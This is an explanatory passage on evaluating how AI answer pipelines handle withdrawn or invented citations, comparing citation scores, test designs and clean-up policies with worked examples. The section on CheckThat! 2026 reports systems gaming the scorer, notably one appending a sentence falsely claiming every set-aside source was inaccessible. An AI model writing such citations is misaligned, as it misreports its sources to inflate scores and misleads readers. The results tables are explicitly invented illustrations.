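Other agents that received the answer also need the notice, and any agent that was paused at the time has to catch up when it resumes. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that returns with an itinerary naming a hotel its team has since replaced. Restoring all of the agent's memory brings back the old hotel, while starting with an empty memory loses the parts of the plan that are still valid. Their system checks each memory against the changes made while the agent was away. In one test, it kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the invalid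 information. It gave no consistent advantage where the updates already specified what they replaced, which is a good reason for the notice to name the withdrawn source and the affected claims.

Some consequences of an answer aren't recorded in any system. If an engineer postponed repairs because the bridge seemed to be below its design limit, correcting C4 doesn't reschedule them. The notice has to reach whoever can review that decision, and it should include an explanation that the 89% depended on a traffic count the publisher has withdrawn.

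## Testing whether the whole procedure works

A clean-up procedure can look much better in tests than it is, because many scores for cited answers measure the citations and not the claims. Deleting a bad citation can raise such a score even if every sentence stays the same.

Suppose that S3 in the bridge example does not exist, so only three of the answer's five citation markers point to real sources. After a program deletes S3's two markers, the share of markers that point to real sources rises from 60% to 100%. The share of supported claims stays at 20%, because only C1 (the opening year) has support before or after the removal.

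### Precision, recall and the claim with no citation

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) defined two scores for the ALCE benchmark, and several later studies use or adapt these scores. A verifier judges whether each sentence is supported.

- *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their cited passages, read together, fully support. A sentence with no citation scores zero.
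- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that belong to a fully supported sentence and are not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it.

The table applies both scores to the bridge answer, counting each claim as one sentence. The last column calculates recall only over cited sentences, as some evaluations do.

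| Version of the answer | Precision | Recall | Recall, cited sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Without S3's markers | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Also without S4's marker on C3 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Without C2, C3 and C4 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Only ALCE's recall penalises claims without citations. It stays at 20% until the program changes the text, whereas precision reaches 100% while all the unsupported claims are still in the answer. The version in the last column also reaches 100%, and its name wrongly suggests that it covers the whole answer.

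ALCE's recall doesn't penalize a program for deleting too much. An answer cut down to C1 alone would score 100%, even if the program had deleted many other supported claims. Gao and colleagues therefore also score correctness, which includes whether the answer contains the expected facts. They point out that an answer made up of the first two sentences of the top search result gets almost perfect citation scores but low correctness, because it leaves out so much.

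The scores are different if S3 is a real report that its publisher has retracted. A verifier that still has access to S3 would accept C2 and C3, so the original answer would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. Deleting S3's markers would lower precision to 67% and recall to 20%. A developer who followed the scores would keep the retracted source. To avoid this, the evaluator has to remove the verifier's access to S3 before scoring either version.

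Using a score to choose answers also makes that score less reliable. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 percentage points but human-judged recall by only 4.6. The measured gain from a clean-up step could be similarly inflated if the step and the evaluation use the same verifier.

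The score also depends on whether the test counts whole sentences or smaller claims. If a sentence gives both the opening year and the traffic figure, but its citation supports only the year, ALCE gives it no credit. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) splits sentences into smaller claims and checks each one against the documents the sentence cites, so this sentence would get half credit. Checking each claim is better for removals because it shows which one lost its support.

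### A score for retracted sources

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score for AI systems that do scientific research:

score = 1 − (retracted citations used without a warning) ÷ max(1, claim-supporting citations)

If S3 is retracted and every marker counts as a claim-supporting citation, the bridge answer scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. After a program deletes S3's two markers, the answer gets a perfect score of 1 − 0/3 = 1, but it still contains the retracted traffic count and the two figures that depend on it, the 25% rise and the 89%.

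The score is also the same for this silent deletion as for better responses. Keeping the markers and adding a warning gives 1, and so does deleting all three affected claims. An answer with no citations also gets 1, because the denominator can't fall below 1.

Chauhan designed the score, which he calls imperfect, to penalise systems that cite retracted work as if it were sound, and it does. He estimates that a system citing broadly from the scientific literature may often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, so the score is informative mainly on contested topics. It also counts citations, which is a problem for testing clean-up steps that may remove a citation but leave its claim.

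Counting claims would fix this. The score would be one minus the share of claims that depend on a retracted source and carry no warning. The bridge answer would score 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 before and after the silent deletion, and its score would rise only if someone removed, repaired or labelled the affected claims. This method needs a record of what each claim depends on, because C4 (89% of the design limit) depends on S3 but never cited it.

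### When unsupported facts leave the score

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates citations in more detail than ALCE. Annotators first decide whether each sentence came from the user's question, the retrieved sources, earlier sentences in the answer, or the model's own knowledge. They rate citations from 1 to 5 only for sentences that draw at least partly on the retrieved sources.

A fact that appears in none of the sources, the question or the rest of the answer is labelled as the model's own knowledge. If S3 does not exist, C2 gets this label and is excluded from the score, although it is the claim that most needs attention. The label is also only an inference, since a model can misread a source or invent a figure.

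This rule makes sense for judging citations, because no citation could improve a sentence that no available source supports. It also had little effect on the benchmark, where only 3.1% of sentences lacked a supporting source. That share could be much higher after a removal. If the annotators could still see a retracted S3, however, they would trace C2 to it and mark the missing citation as an error, so the recommended edit would restore the retracted source.

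CiteEval handles partly supported sentences better. Annotators can add a citation numbered 0 to mark a fact from the model's own knowledge, and a sentence with that citation can't get the top rating. Xu and colleagues argue that any citation on a partly supported sentence may lead readers to trust all of it. This might happen with C3 after it loses S3.

They also compare two ways of scoring uncited sentences. "Full" scoring penalises sentences that lack a needed citation, while "Cited" scoring ignores all uncited sentences.

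| Model | Full | Cited | Sentences without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70b | 0.909 | 0.926 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.898 | 0.949 | 20% |
| LongCite-9B | 0.564 | 0.843 | 44% |

CiteEval's Cited scoring ignores sentences without citations, which can change how models rank. GPT-4o leads Llama under Cited scoring but trails it under Full scoring. LongCite-9B gains the most from Cited scoring because it has the most uncited sentences. A program that deletes citation markers leaves more sentences uncited, and Cited scoring would ignore them. Anyone evaluating such a program should therefore use Full scoring and add back the unsupported facts that CiteEval excludes.

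### Citations written for the scorer

Teams optimised for citation scores in the fact-checking contest CheckThat! 2026, which Hasan and colleagues' system entered. The organisers averaged four scores for each generated article: similarity in meaning to an article by human fact-checkers, citation precision, citation recall, and coverage, the share of the supplied sources that the generated article cites at least once.

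The system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* sets aside sources that are empty or seem irrelevant before the model writes. A program then adds the sentence "The following sources were consulted but could not be accessed" to the finished article, with a citation to each. The paper states that this is meant to raise the automatic scores and doesn't reflect real use of the sources. The sentence is inaccurate for some of them, because the program had text for those pages and the system had set them aside only because that text was too unlike the claim.

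The system averaged 0.428, compared with 0.272 for the organisers' baseline. About 92% of that lead came from coverage, where the system scored 0.902 and the baseline 0.329. The system scored slightly lower than the baseline on similarity in meaning. The added sentence was only one cause of the high coverage, because the system also selected at least one sentence from every relevant source for the model to read.

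*UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the runner-up, which filled in a template instead of having a model write the article. For each source, it copied a sentence and added "According to" and the website's name. It chose the sentences using the same small model and prompt that the contest used for judging. Articles drafted by language models scored lower than the template, although Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that templates don't produce the fluent prose that journalism needs.

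The winning team had a citation recall of 0.671, more than twice the runner-up's 0.299, but a coverage of only 0.563. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the team left out citations that the judge would have rejected, though they haven't tested this.

The contest's rules would reward a clean-up step that deleted rejected citations but kept the sentences. Suppose an article has ten sentences, each citing a different source, and the judge accepts three of the citations. The article's precision and recall are 0.3 and its coverage is 1. If a program deletes the seven rejected citations, precision and recall rise to 1 and coverage falls to 0.3. If the score for meaning stays the same, the average rises by 0.175, almost three times the gap between the top two teams, although the reader gets the same ten sentences with seven fewer citations.

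### A test with known answers

A better test uses answers for which the tester knows what each claim depends on. The tester can write short documents with invented facts, which the model can't have learned in training, and have the model answer questions about them. Two people then record which sources, or combinations of sources, support each claim. The tester removes sources according to a plan, which could look like this for the bridge example.

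| Source removed | Type | Correct outcome | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Sole source of C2 | C2, C3 and C4 lose support | C4 stays because it has no marker |
| S1 | Alternative source for C1 | C1 stays and cites S2 | C1 disappears |
| S4 | Joint source for C3 | C3 and C4 lose support, C2 stays | C3 stays because it still cites S3 |
| S1, then S2 | Both alternatives | C1 loses support after the second removal | The program judges each removal separately |
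| A source that no claim uses | Control | Nothing changes | The model drops other claims |

The plan needs cases where the claim should stay as well as cases where it should be removed. If every removed source were the only support for its claim, the test would miss the main error that Park and colleagues found, which was dropping conclusions that still had support. A procedure that deletes every claim that depended on a removed source would also get a perfect score. The test should also wrongly label some sound sources as invented and remove them, to measure how often the procedure restores them.

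*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing test. It planted errors in citations to pages of scanned documents, such as a wrong page number, an invented claim or a changed value, and also included correct citations. A program searched each document to confirm that the planted errors were real errors. It discarded 72 of the 1,000 cases, 32 because the document happened to support the claim and 40 because the evidence appeared more than once. A test that removes sources needs the same search, because a claim is still supported after its "sole" source is removed if another document repeats the fact.

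People also need to check the labels. Qian and colleagues found that 450 of the citations were correct in a second set of 2,468 apparent errors that models had made naturally. Under the original labels, a verifier given only the text of each page seemed better than one also given the page's image. The ranking reversed after human review, because the text-only verifier had rejected 44% to 49% of the correct citations, while the one given both had rejected only 5% to 12%.

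Each policy then handles every case once, starting from the same saved answer. Six measures cover the main ways it can succeed or fail:

- *Unsupported claims kept* are claims that lost their support and stay in the text. The tester counts those with a note separately, and also claims like C5 (the bridge is painted green) that never had support.
- *Supported claims lost* are claims that the remaining sources support but the new answer omits.
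- *New errors* are false or unsupported statements that weren't in the original, including wrong notes and citations.
- *Text retained* is the share of the original wording that survives.
- *Cost* includes computing, delay and any time people spend on review.
- *Readers' judgment* is how well people can tell which claims have support. Each reader should see only one version of an answer.

Reporting the measures together makes it harder for a policy to score well by doing only one thing. In their test, Qian and colleagues reported both citation precision and the share of correct claims kept, so that mass deletion of claims couldn't pass as an improvement.

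| System | Citation precision, before and after | Correct claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| AtomCite, with three different models | 34% → 87–90% | 92–93% |
| CiteFix | 34% → 50% | 100% |
| RARR | 34% → 37% | 94% |

CiteFix keeps every correct claim because it never deletes any. RARR changed something in only 15.7% of the faulty cases. AtomCite did much better, but it looks for a replacement page only within two pages of the cited page. In about 31% of the wrong-page cases, the right page was further away, and AtomCite's rule is then to delete the claim, even though the document supports it. A test should count these deletions as supported claims lost.

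Losses of this kind can be large when a model rewrites a whole text. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), reports by OpenAI's deep research agent had on average 7.0 fewer supported claims and 11.2 fewer citations after revision. Another agent, Sonar, left 68% of its reports with no citations after reflecting on its draft. A third, LC ODR, added many claims when it reflected, but supported claims didn't increase proportionally, so the tester would count many additions as new errors.

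The most accurate option can also be too expensive to use. AtomCite's full check, which reads page images, costs two to three times as much as a check that reads the text with its layout. Preventing unsupported claims may cost less than checking for them afterward. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, showing the model more of each source before it wrote added only about 235 output tokens to a brief of 1,439, though the model also had more to read.

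### How the choice depends on the cost of each error

The results in this example are invented. A test uses 100 answers containing 1,000 claims, and the removals leave 300 of those claims without support. A verifier flags 250 of the 300, and wrongly flags 100 of the 700 claims that still have support. In the reader test, each flagged claim has a note. People accept every claim that has no note and look into the rest, setting aside 200 of the 250 unsupported claims and 30 of the 100 supported ones.

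| Invented results | Delete markers | Add notes | Rewrite claims | Delete claims | Fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims kept | 300 | 300 | 55 | 50 | 10 |
| Of these, accepted by readers | 300 | 100 | 55 | 50 | 10 |
| Supported claims lost or set aside | 0 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 220 |
| New errors in the claims | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Text retained | 100% | 100% | 80% | 65% | 40% |
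| Cost per answer | under 1 cent | 2 cents | 5 cents | 2 cents | 8 cents |

No policy is best on every row, so the tester has to decide how bad each error is. Let *r* be the cost of an unsupported claim that a reader accepts, relative to the cost of losing a supported claim. If a new error costs as much as an accepted unsupported claim, the total is

total = *r* × (unsupported claims accepted + new errors) + supported claims lost or set aside

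The lowest total in each row is in bold.

| *r* | Delete markers | Add notes | Rewrite claims | Delete claims | Fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | **80** | 87.5 | 125 | 230 |
| 1 | 300 | 130 | **125** | 150 | 240 |
| 3 | 900 | 330 | 275 | **250** | 280 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 1,030 | 800 | 600 | **420** |

With the same test results, each of the five policies is best at some value of *r*. Four of them are each best in at least one row of the table. Deleting only the markers is best if *r* is below 0.15, which means that losing one supported claim is worse than readers accepting six unsupported ones. It is hard to think of a setting where that applies, except perhaps when nearly all the unsupported claims are known to be true.

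Weighting new errors more heavily changes the choice again. The reason for doing so is that a rewrite that gives the wrong year is false, while an unsupported claim from the original answer may well be true. If a new error counts three times as much as an accepted unsupported claim, the total for rewriting at *r* = 1 rises from 125 to 165, and adding notes becomes the best policy.

The case for notes depends almost entirely on the reader test. Suppose readers don't check the noted claims and set aside half of them, supported or not. They would then accept 175 unsupported claims and lose 50 supported ones. At *r* = 0.5 the total is 137.5, halfway between deleting markers (150) and deleting claims (125). If readers set aside a different share, the total would move towards one of these figures but never below both, because they would treat some noted claims as if they had been deleted and the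 rest as if they had no note. Notes can therefore beat both policies only if readers set aside unsupported claims more often than supported ones. A test that only counts how many notes a system displays can't show whether they do.

Computing costs matter less in this example. At *r* = 10, a fresh run beats deleting claims by 180 points and costs $6 more for the 100 answers. The extra $6 would change the choice only if losing a supported claim costs less than about 3 cents. The cost of human review could change it much more easily, since someone has to check every claim in a fresh answer.

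Small gaps between policies may be due to chance. The difference between 125 and 130 at *r* = 1 comes from a few claims, and one badly handled answer could account for all of them. Qian and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole documents instead of single claims, which allows for errors that occur together. A tester can do the same with whole answers and check how often the preferred policy changes.
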